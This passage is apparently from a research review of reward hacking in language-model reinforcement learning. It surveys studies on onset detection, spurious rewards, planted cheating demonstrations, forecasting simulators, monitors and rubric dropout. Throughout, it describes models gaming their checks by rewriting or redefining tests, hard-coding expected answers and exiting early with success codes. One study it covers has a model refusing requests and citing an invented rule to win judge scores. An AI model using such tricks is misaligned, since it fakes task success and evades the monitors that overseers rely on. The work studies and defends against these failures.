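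Reward hacking never appeared in two further settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for training to find them in the available time. This would fit the evidence on frequency, but they do not report starting rates for any feature, so the study cannot show how much of the variation in onset comes from overlap with success and how much from differences in starting frequency.

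### A language-model agent that looks for the onset

CHERRL can also be used to test detection methods, because the training step at which exploitation begins is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log containing only prompts, answers, rubrics and the biased score. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply.

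The best version missed the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual format run. General-purpose coding agents missed by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and letting it see the scores did not help. A monitor that looks at answers one step at a time probably misses shortcuts that seem harmless until they are compared with earlier answers.

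The agent examined the logs after training, so the test doesn't show that it could have stopped a run in time. The researchers tested it only on the six runs with reward hacking and left out the two without, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. The agent identified when the hacking began more reliably than what caused it. For the run that rewarded a warm tone, the version of the agent with the smallest total error placed the onset to within seven steps but wrongly attributed the hacking to padding with comments about the answer.

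### When success is rare

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) provides a formula that combines frequency with overlap. It describes the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. If a share p of the starting model's answers has some feature, optimization changes that share by

p(1 − p) × (W_with − W_without) / W_all

where W is the average of exp(reward / β) among answers with the feature, without it, or overall. Frequency enters through p(1 − p). Overlap with success enters through the difference between W_with and W_without, because a feature that accompanies good answers shares in their reward. Prime Intellect's word experiments mainly varied the first factor, and CHERRL's odds ratio is a rough measure of part of the second.

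Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the feature adds a bonus of 0.5. The table gives the average reward of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it, using CHERRL's odds ratios for VerInstruct. The success rates are for answers without the feature.

| Feature | Success rate 50% | Success rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise (odds ratio 0.53) | 0.35 | 0.495 |
| Lexical (odds ratio 1.09) | 0.52 | 0.501 |

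At a 50% success rate, self-praise loses almost a third of its bonus because it tends to accompany failures. At 1%, there is almost no success to lose, so the two features raise reward by practically the same amount. On very hard tasks, low overlap with success should therefore cause almost no delay, and starting frequency and bonus size should determine which shortcut spreads first. CHERRL's results, taken directly, would instead predict that self-praise still emerges late. Neither study tested this, because neither varied overlap and difficulty together.

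Even at a 50% success rate, the lexical feature's reward advantage is only about 1.5 times that of self-praise, yet self-praise took four times as long to reach onset. In this simplified calculation, overlap can't explain the whole delay, and a difference in starting frequency is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. But starting frequency alone doesn't determine the order either, since Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that a policy with a higher starting rate of hacking could take longer to reach onset.

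Prime Intellect's account gives a clearer prediction when success is rare. Shortcuts of every kind should spread faster because the real task provides almost no competing signal. Wong and colleagues' results on hard coding problems support this for one loophole. The prediction is weaker for essays and other tasks with graded scores, where the scorer may still detect real differences between bad answers. A feature can then be more common among the slightly better failures, which an odds ratio based on a pass mark would miss.

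The odds ratio is also hard to estimate when success is rare. If 1% of answers succeed and an unrelated feature appears in 1%, only about one answer in 10,000 has both. If scores are graded, an auditor can count how often the starting model produces each feature and compare the average scores of answers with and without it on each prompt. This gives a usable estimate from far fewer samples.

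## How model family and earlier training change the shortcuts found

How often a starting model uses a shortcut helps predict how soon training will spread it, but doesn't explain why two models differ. A model that never edits a test file may be unable to write the code, may have no information that the edit would earn reward, or may have both the ability and the information but no tendency to try. The reason matters for forecasting because a larger model may have the missing ability, a changed prompt can supply the missing information, and a few examples in the training data can turn an unused ability into a habit.

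Before training begins, an auditor can test whether a model is able to exploit a loophole, whether it knows about the loophole, and how likely it is to use it. If the model fails even when the prompt describes the loophole in full and asks for it, it lacks the ability. If it succeeds only with the description, it lacks knowledge of the loophole. Its tendency is measured by how often it exploits the loophole under the ordinary training prompt. We can't tell which of these factors led to the absurd jokes and empty openers such as "Solution" in earlier runs, because none of those runs compared several starting models under the same reward.

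### Exploits that models use only when asked

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, comes closest to separating ability from tendency. The group built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker shows whether the code works. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change the inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

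The researchers first tried reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. They varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that gap overstated the hacking, because some faulty checkers had too few tests and passed honest but buggy programs.

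They then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Two of the models found exploits equally well when asked to, but behaved very differently when not asked.

| Model after fine-tuning | Held-out exploits found when asked | When not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

When not asked to use exploits, GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, used about 70% as many as when asked, while Qwen used less than 15% as many. A difference in ability cannot easily explain this gap, though it could explain why the smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, failed to find many types of exploit.

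The comparison does not fully separate tendency from knowledge, because a model asked to look for exploits also learns that they exist. It also measures the models after fine-tuning, so it shows how far a taught tendency carries over to new exploits, and this may differ from each model's original tendency. EleutherAI suggests that Qwen's reinforcement learning was slow because the taught tendency carried over only weakly. That remains a guess, since the slow runs used smaller Qwen models and the researchers had not yet run the same training on GPT-OSS.

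The slow learning also isn't a general property of Qwen 3. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-4B learned to rig the tests in every run on hard problems. A single trick worked on every problem there, so each success reinforced the same behaviour. When 26 exploits are spread over the problems, a success on one problem helps with most others only if the model generalises from it.

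### Random rewards that raise maths scores

Rewards that contain no information about quality offer another way to study the starting model, because they don't indicate which behaviour the policy should adopt. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on maths questions and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The format reward gave 1 to any response with a boxed answer. The incorrect reward used only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched that answer. The random reward gave each response 1 or 0 with equal probability.

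Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, started with 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised this by 29.1 percentage points, incorrect rewards by 24.1, random rewards by 21.4 and format rewards by 13.8. The incorrect, random and format rewards usually improved Llama and OLMo models only slightly, or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its solutions and then wrote down what the code would output, although it could not run the code. The table shows how common this habit was before training and how accurate the answers were with and without it. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

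| Starting model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Effect of forcing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | −21.6 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0%. Only the lower figure is consistent with an overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

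Models that write code often do not necessarily use it well. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in nearly every answer but did poorly with it, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code less often and did well with it. Spurious rewards, including the incorrect reward, pushed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code to 90% or more. The incorrect reward also raised accuracy in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but made code less common.

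Code reasoning helped the model solve problems, so it is not a shortcut in the sense of reward hacking. It also explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise in code use from 65% to 95% would have added about 10 points, less than half of what random rewards achieved. When the researchers rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, the same condition turned losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 points with the incorrect reward, presumably because writing Python had been hurting the model's performance.

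### How a coin toss could strengthen a habit

Random rewards should cancel out on average, because a given habit is equally likely to receive a positive or negative advantage. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far an update can move the policy from the version that generated the answers. With a typical limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops pushing a word's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. In both cases, an advantage of the opposite sign can still push the probability back.

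For most words, these two corrections pull the probability back towards where it started. But a word with a probability of 90% cannot rise by a fifth, because that would take it to 108%. Only the correction that pushes it back up after a fall applies, so on average the word becomes more likely. Over many words, this could strengthen whatever the model already did most often. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

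Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. With nearly the same settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the model's tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5 family. A Llama model fine-tuned on a stronger reasoning model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training became unstable.

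Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong relative to the training questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when they switched to harder competition problems, while two stronger models still gained. Their theory can explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. By their formula, the average signal lost to random rewards equals the signal that correct rewards would have given to right answers, so random rewards do not reinforce right answers on average, whether the model is strong or weak.

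### Memorised problems and weak baselines

Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

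Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that spurious rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The evidence of memorisation is strong, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gains, because the new problems were a different type of task as well as unseen. For example, a habit of writing code that nobody runs may help with a geometry problem but not with a ten-step calculation. However, results from Shao and colleagues also fit the contamination account. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, the rewards other than correct ones changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

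Some of the apparent improvement may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had significantly under-reported accuracy before training, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Wu and colleagues found that one cause was the official chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns. It sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen models that had never been trained on it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

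Given these criticisms, the 21.4-point gain cannot be taken as evidence of new mathematical ability, and the revised version of *Spurious Rewards* also warns that such gains may not reflect new ability. The criticisms weaken the claim about starting models less, because the model already had whichever ability training strengthened, whether that was code reasoning, recall of known problems or use of the expected answer format.

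The claim that only Qwen models respond to spurious rewards is weaker. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never used code to solve them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When these questions included an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The study also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. One changed more than the other, so the difference must come from the starting models.

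*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, a rise in a benchmark score after training does not show that the policy learned anything from the scorer. *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a random reward as a control. If a scorer produces no larger gain than the random reward on the same starting model, the gain is not evidence that the scores carry useful information.

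### Planting a shortcut with a few demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning, and those answers can contain shortcuts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a game in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or making the test always pass. A separate hidden check shows whether it solved the original puzzle.

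With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test, as many developers would. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, had passed by cheating.

Models fine-tuned on this set almost never cheated at first. But most began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in over 96% of their answers. When the researchers removed the few cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero, so those examples were responsible rather than fine-tuning in general.

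Those demonstrations may have had more effect because o4-mini cheated when it could not find a solution. A model that imitated this would tend to cheat on puzzles it found hard, where it would also produce the fewest honest solutions for training to reward instead.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Higher shares led to earlier cheating in all three small models, but Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three shares. The same model had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many cheating examples as the 5% version but also far more honest ones. For models of this size, the share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number, although the two sets also differed in the total amount of training.

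Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated set. This does not show that it is resistant to reward hacking, because the researchers did not try higher shares of cheating examples on it, and its smaller relative learned to cheat at those higher shares. How readily a model finds a shortcut can also depend on the type of shortcut. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described at the start, Llama-3.1-8B learned to earn top scores from a judge by refusing requests and citing an invented rule.

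Earlier training may determine both whether a model finds a shortcut and which one it finds. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on the demonstrations, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without them, always changed the target to match a sum it could compute. The demonstrations are a likely reason for the difference, but the models also differ in size, and the study did not train the same model both with and without demonstrations.

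Countdown-Code isolates the effect of earlier data but not the reason for it, because each demonstration shows that the loophole exists, gives the code for it and makes its use more likely. Later tests suggest that the tendency extends beyond the particular trick. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, a monitoring model flagged 3% of the passing solutions from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as reward hacking, and 38% after both stages of training. The flagged solutions mostly copied values from the visible tests, a different trick from the one the model had learned in the arithmetic game.

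### Knowing about a loophole without using it

Documents can teach a model about hacks with much less demonstration. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used this method on a Claude model. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the Anthropic researchers told the model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The result shows what a model does with a loophole it has learned about, but not how likely it was to discover the loophole unaided. Both studies mainly tested whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. Anthropic found that it did, while the replication by Golechha and colleagues found this only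 inconsistently.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models. They generated about 70,000 documents, including fake news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on these documents, then on ordinary instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning on programming problems where all three tricks worked.

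Before reinforcement learning, the documents had made the models much more likely to mention the specific tricks but barely more likely to use them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned the tricks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On programming problems with no hints, they used the tricks extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

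Whether a model never tries a trick or tries it extremely rarely can be decisive in reinforcement learning. The outcome depended on the model and on how it had learned about the tricks.

| Source of knowledge | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the training prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Synthetic documents only | Learned to hack | Did not learn |
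| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

Although the prompts with descriptions included a request not to use the tricks, all four models still learned to use them at most of the KL penalty strengths. GPT-OSS therefore had the ability and could develop the tendency when the prompt described the tricks, but knowledge stored in its weights was not enough in these runs. The study separates knowledge from use better than Countdown-Code does, but its comparison runs switched off the loopholes instead of withholding the documents, so they cannot show how often Olmo would have found the tricks without reading about them.

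The two families also differed in their earlier training, which confounds the comparison. The Olmo models came from checkpoints with no assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models had been through OpenAI's full training. That training may have made GPT-OSS less likely to cheat unprompted. GPT-OSS may also have solved more of the problems honestly, which would have left less reward to gain from cheating.

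Training on documents can sometimes change behaviour directly. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that fine-tuning a model on documents about reward hacking changed how often it hacked. Most of the change came in the first 64 steps, which covered about 59 million tokens, and the researchers name this large volume of text as a key limitation. In Countdown-Code, fewer than 200 demonstrations were enough to prepare several models for cheating. Examples of a shortcut in use therefore seem to have a much stronger effect than descriptions of it, though nobody has compared the two on the same model and task.

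An auditor cannot rank model families by how prone they are to reward hacking, as the results for GPT-OSS show. After fine-tuning on worked examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B was much more likely than Qwen 3 to use new ones without being asked. But the same model failed to learn exploits in training after it was given documents about them, while both Olmo models succeeded.

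## Forecasting and delaying the spread of a shortcut

A model's family poorly predicts how it will behave under a flawed reward, so a developer needs a forecast for the particular run. SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to a small number of real training runs, provides one. They collected 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems, using some to fit the simulator and others to test it. The runs covered two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and 33 combinations of settings that included the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. Together they took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

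In most of the runs, the policy could earn full reward by redefining the function that ran the tests. In the other 20, it could hard-code the answers to the examples shown in the prompt. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step where at least half the sampled answers are hacks.

### How the simulator works

SimHack does not model the policy's text or weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is anything else. The starting values come from a large sample of the untrained policy's answers. Each simulated training step then has four parts:

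1. Take the problems scheduled for that step and draw a group of outcomes for each from its current probabilities.
2. Compare each outcome's reward with its group's average, as GRPO does.
3. Use these results to shift the odds of correct answers and hacks on every problem, including problems outside the batch. One part of the shift is a direct push, and the other is proportional to how far training has already moved that problem's odds.
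4. Smooth the shift over recent steps and scale it by the learning rate.

The simulator learns from real runs how strongly a hack on one problem affects each of the others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then simulated 100 runs of the larger model for each of eight new combinations of settings. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

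Five real runs with the same settings gave a worse forecast, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Onset varies so much between repeats that the median of five runs is noisy, and averaging over 100 simulated runs removes much of that noise.

The 11.3% average error makes SimHack look slightly more accurate than it is. Both methods have zero error in one of the eight settings, which used a lower learning rate. Probably no run reached onset there, and the researchers record such runs as reaching it at the final step. Without that setting, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. SimHack was also barely better than real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, which matters more to someone who wants to stop training in time.

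The ten reference runs take about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so the simulator saves compute once it replaces three real runs. This excludes the initial sampling of 1,024 answers for each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, the same number that 20 training runs of average length would generate at the usual 256 per step. The method also needs reference runs in which the policy uses the shortcut, and a detector that recognises it, so it cannot forecast a shortcut that nobody has identified.

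### Why the starting rate is not enough

In Deng and colleagues' runs, a policy that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach onset, whereas Prime Intellect's planted words spread sooner if they were more common at the start. These results are compatible because Prime Intellect used the same model throughout, on a task with no other requirements competing with the hidden reward. Different policies usually also differ in how often they solve the task.

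Suppose a hack and a correct answer each earn 1 and anything else earns 0. Policy A hacks in 0.5% of its answers and solves half the problems, while policy B hacks in 0.3% and solves 2%. Under the idealised growth law given earlier, a rare shortcut grows at a rate proportional to the gap between its reward and the average reward. That gap is about 0.50 for A and 0.98 for B, so hacking spreads about twice as fast in B and soon becomes more common there than in A.

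Onset also depends on the training settings. With the same starting policy, Deng and colleagues got very different onsets by changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. Onset came earlier with more answers per problem, presumably because a rare hack was then more likely to be sampled. Starting frequency is therefore more useful for comparing shortcuts within one planned run than for comparing models or settings.

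An average hack rate can also obscure which type of hack will spread. In the runs with visible examples, many of the policy's early failures were faulty programs that happened to pass the examples. Deliberate hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually became the most common hack. On the problem that SimHack ranked as most likely to spread hacking, a program for counting ways to colour a grid returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. The policy can reuse hard-coding on any problem with visible examples, but it learns little that it can reuse from an accidental pass. Auditors should therefore count each type of hack separately.

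### Changing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a safer order for the same problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four with the best forecasts and ran real training on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orders (random, easy first, hack-prone first and hack-prone last). The share of problems solved honestly before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. They did not run training on the hand-designed orders that the simulator ranked lower, so the delay may be due as much to the hand design as to the forecasts.

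Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come last, and correct answers to them are too rare to compete strongly with hacks. That would fit the finding that planted shortcuts spread faster when the real task was too hard for the model.

Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend easier problems or curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easy tasks. Their experiment supports only the use of easier problems, because it replaced hard problems with easier ones and did not vary the order. Policies trained on the easiest set also scored about 4 percentage points higher on the test problems than those trained on the hardest. Easy problems probably help most when they are spread throughout the run, so that training keeps reinforcing honest answers while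 the policy attempts the hard problems.

### Measuring hacks that are still rare

Once training has started, a count of hacks is the simplest warning sign. But if only one answer in 10,000 is a hack, a sample of a few hundred will usually contain none. EleutherAI tried to measure such rare hacks by importance sampling, which samples rare events more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

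The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20B on exploits that came without reasoning, then had it solve the same problems and write out its reasoning. They gave the first words of this reasoning to the model under study, which finished the answer. They weighted each successful exploit by the studied model's probability of writing that opening unaided, divided by the copy's probability. For example, if the studied model were 1,000 times less likely than the copy to write each opening, and 20% of the completed answers were exploits, the estimated exploit rate would be 0.02%.

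The table compares these estimates with rates that the researchers measured by sampling up to 64 ordinary answers per problem.

| Training step | Estimated exploits per million answers | Measured exploits per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 |

The early estimates were far too low. At the rate measured at step 1, a run of 50,000 answers would contain about 15 exploits, but the estimate implied almost no chance of even one. By step 100, the estimate was impossibly high, at more than one exploit per answer.

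The method misses early exploits because its openings contain explicit reasoning about how to cheat, which most early exploits lacked. At step 15, 62.5% of real exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning, and EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental. By step 44, that share had fallen to 17%.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed 10% of answers. Types that passed this threshold had steeper slopes than types that did not in 90% of comparisons at the earliest cutoff, and in all of them at the next. However, eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on exploits, which made the prediction easy. The models were also trained by supervised fine-tuning, and the method has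 not yet been tested on a reinforcement learning run. A rising estimate is therefore a reason to look more closely at a run, but a low estimate does not show that the run is safe.

### Asking the policy about the scorer

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, try to forecast shortcuts from what the policy has learned about gaps in its reward. They call this knowledge PRIME. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on programming problems whose tests it could pass in three ways without solving the problem.

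At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete tests. They asked the policy whether each program was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what loophole it used. Two judge models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs on which the policy earned at least 4 on all three questions.

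The three kinds of knowledge appeared in order. The policy's assessments of correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its predictions about the tests at step 47 and its explanations of loopholes at step 103. The onset of hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checks, came at about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before onset. On the average curves, it reached 0.15 more than 60 steps before onset and 0.55 about 20 steps before.

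The score also helped predict later hacking when the current hack rate was misleading. Checkpoints with a high score but a hack rate under 5% averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, while those with a low score and a hack rate of 15% to 30% averaged only 25%.

The 0.35 threshold comes from the same runs it describes, so another policy may need a different one. The questions also require examples of a known loophole. And models don't always learn to use the tricks they know. The GPT-OSS models discussed earlier could name tricks they had read about, but did not learn to use them in training unless the prompt described them.

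The study also shows a risk in repairing a scorer and continuing from the same checkpoint. Beigi and colleagues took a policy that hacked in 40% of its answers and switched it to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but its warning score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas the original run took 164 steps to reach that rate. The policy's retained knowledge of the shortcut may explain this, although a policy that still hacks in 3% of its answers also has a head start over one that almost never does. A developer who repairs a scorer should therefore return to a checkpoint from before the shortcut began to spread, in case the repair is incomplete.

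### Dropping part of the rubric

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the policy a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of the criteria at each step. It always keeps at least three criteria and scores all answers to a prompt on the same ones, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

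They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and more expensive judge, graded each model's answers to separate test questions. The table gives the average of Sonnet's scores over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Model | Medical, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
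|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The researchers tried dropping 60% of the criteria only on the 8B model and medical questions, where it lowered the score by half a point. They also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout, dropping each independently half the time removes both a quarter of the time, while dropping them as a block removes both half the time. Dropping criteria in blocks raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points and requires one pass over the rubrics before training to group the criteria.

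Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. In the one setting with repeats, the 4B model on medical questions, one run with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and another scored 23.1, about the same as the full rubric. The science gains at 8B are more convincing because they are much larger.

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but hardly changed the peak. With the full rubric, the 8B model's science score reached 67.5 near step 200, about 10 points above the later average of the best dropout run. On medical questions, the score peaked near step 240, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. Stopping near the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, if the developer could afford a stronger judge to find the peak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

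Dropout probably helps less when every answer in the pool is poor. Suppose eight answers all fail every criterion about content and differ only in how well they are organised. When the organisation criterion stays in the rubric, the group-relative advantages are the same as without dropout, because dividing by the spread of the group's scores cancels any change in scale. When it is dropped, all eight scores tie and the group has no effect on training. A 50% dropout rate therefore halves how often training rewards organisation, which should delay the shortcut but not stop it. Merging scores that differ by less than a set margin, as in the clustering method described earlier, could remove the reward completely if organisation changes the score by less than that margin.

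### Penalising or removing suspected hacks

A developer who can describe a shortcut can use a monitor to flag answers that contain it. The monitor may be a judge or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Training can then subtract a penalty from a flagged answer's reward or exclude the answer from the update.

A December 2025 comparison of these interventions used LeetCode problems and three runs per setting. Without a monitor, the trained policy hacked 79% of the time. With a perfect monitor, the rate was close to zero under penalties and 0.9% under screening. These policies also solved more problems than ones trained without the loophole. With less accurate monitors, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening but reduced coding ability more. A run with an activation monitor took about three and a half hours on five H200 GPUs and cost around $60.

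The difficulty of the task matters here as well, as the rewards in later work by Wong and colleagues show. A correct program earned 3.5 and one that merely compiled earned 0.5. Suppose a monitor classifies 90% of answers correctly, with random errors, and any answer it flags as a hack loses 3. A hack then earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns more, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

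If the chance of success is only 2%, however, an honest attempt earns 0.26 and the hack earns more despite the monitor. The penalty would have to rise to about 3.7 to make the two equal. Real monitors are less reliable than in this calculation, because policies can learn hacks that go undetected, especially when penalties dominate the reward.

Wong and colleagues recommend a monitor that catches most hacks even if it raises more false alarms, a larger judge, and, for activation monitors, screening instead of penalties. They tested a package of such changes, along with easier prompts, on two other tasks. In medical conversations, where the policy earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the package with a judge lowered the rate of agreement by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor. In short biographies, where the policy invented facts to earn marks for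 detail, it lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 points. With an activation monitor, the improvement on biographies was only 9 points.

### Prompts that forbid or permit the shortcut

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, but the results differ between studies. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five finished models exploited loopholes less often when the prompt forbade it, though none stopped completely. Prohibitions have worked less well during training. Prime Intellect's hidden word spread faster when the prompt ruled out metals, and Golechha and colleagues asked models not to use certain tricks, but the models learned them anyway. A prohibition may make the shortcut rarer at first, but it leaves the reward unchanged and may also give the policy a hint about what to try.

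Inoculation prompting instead permits or requests the shortcut in the training prompt, and the developer removes this instruction before using the model. The developer wants the policy to learn the shortcut as a response to the instruction rather than as a general habit. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes ways to cheat on programming tests, then asks the model to use them, saying this will help the developers find weaknesses.

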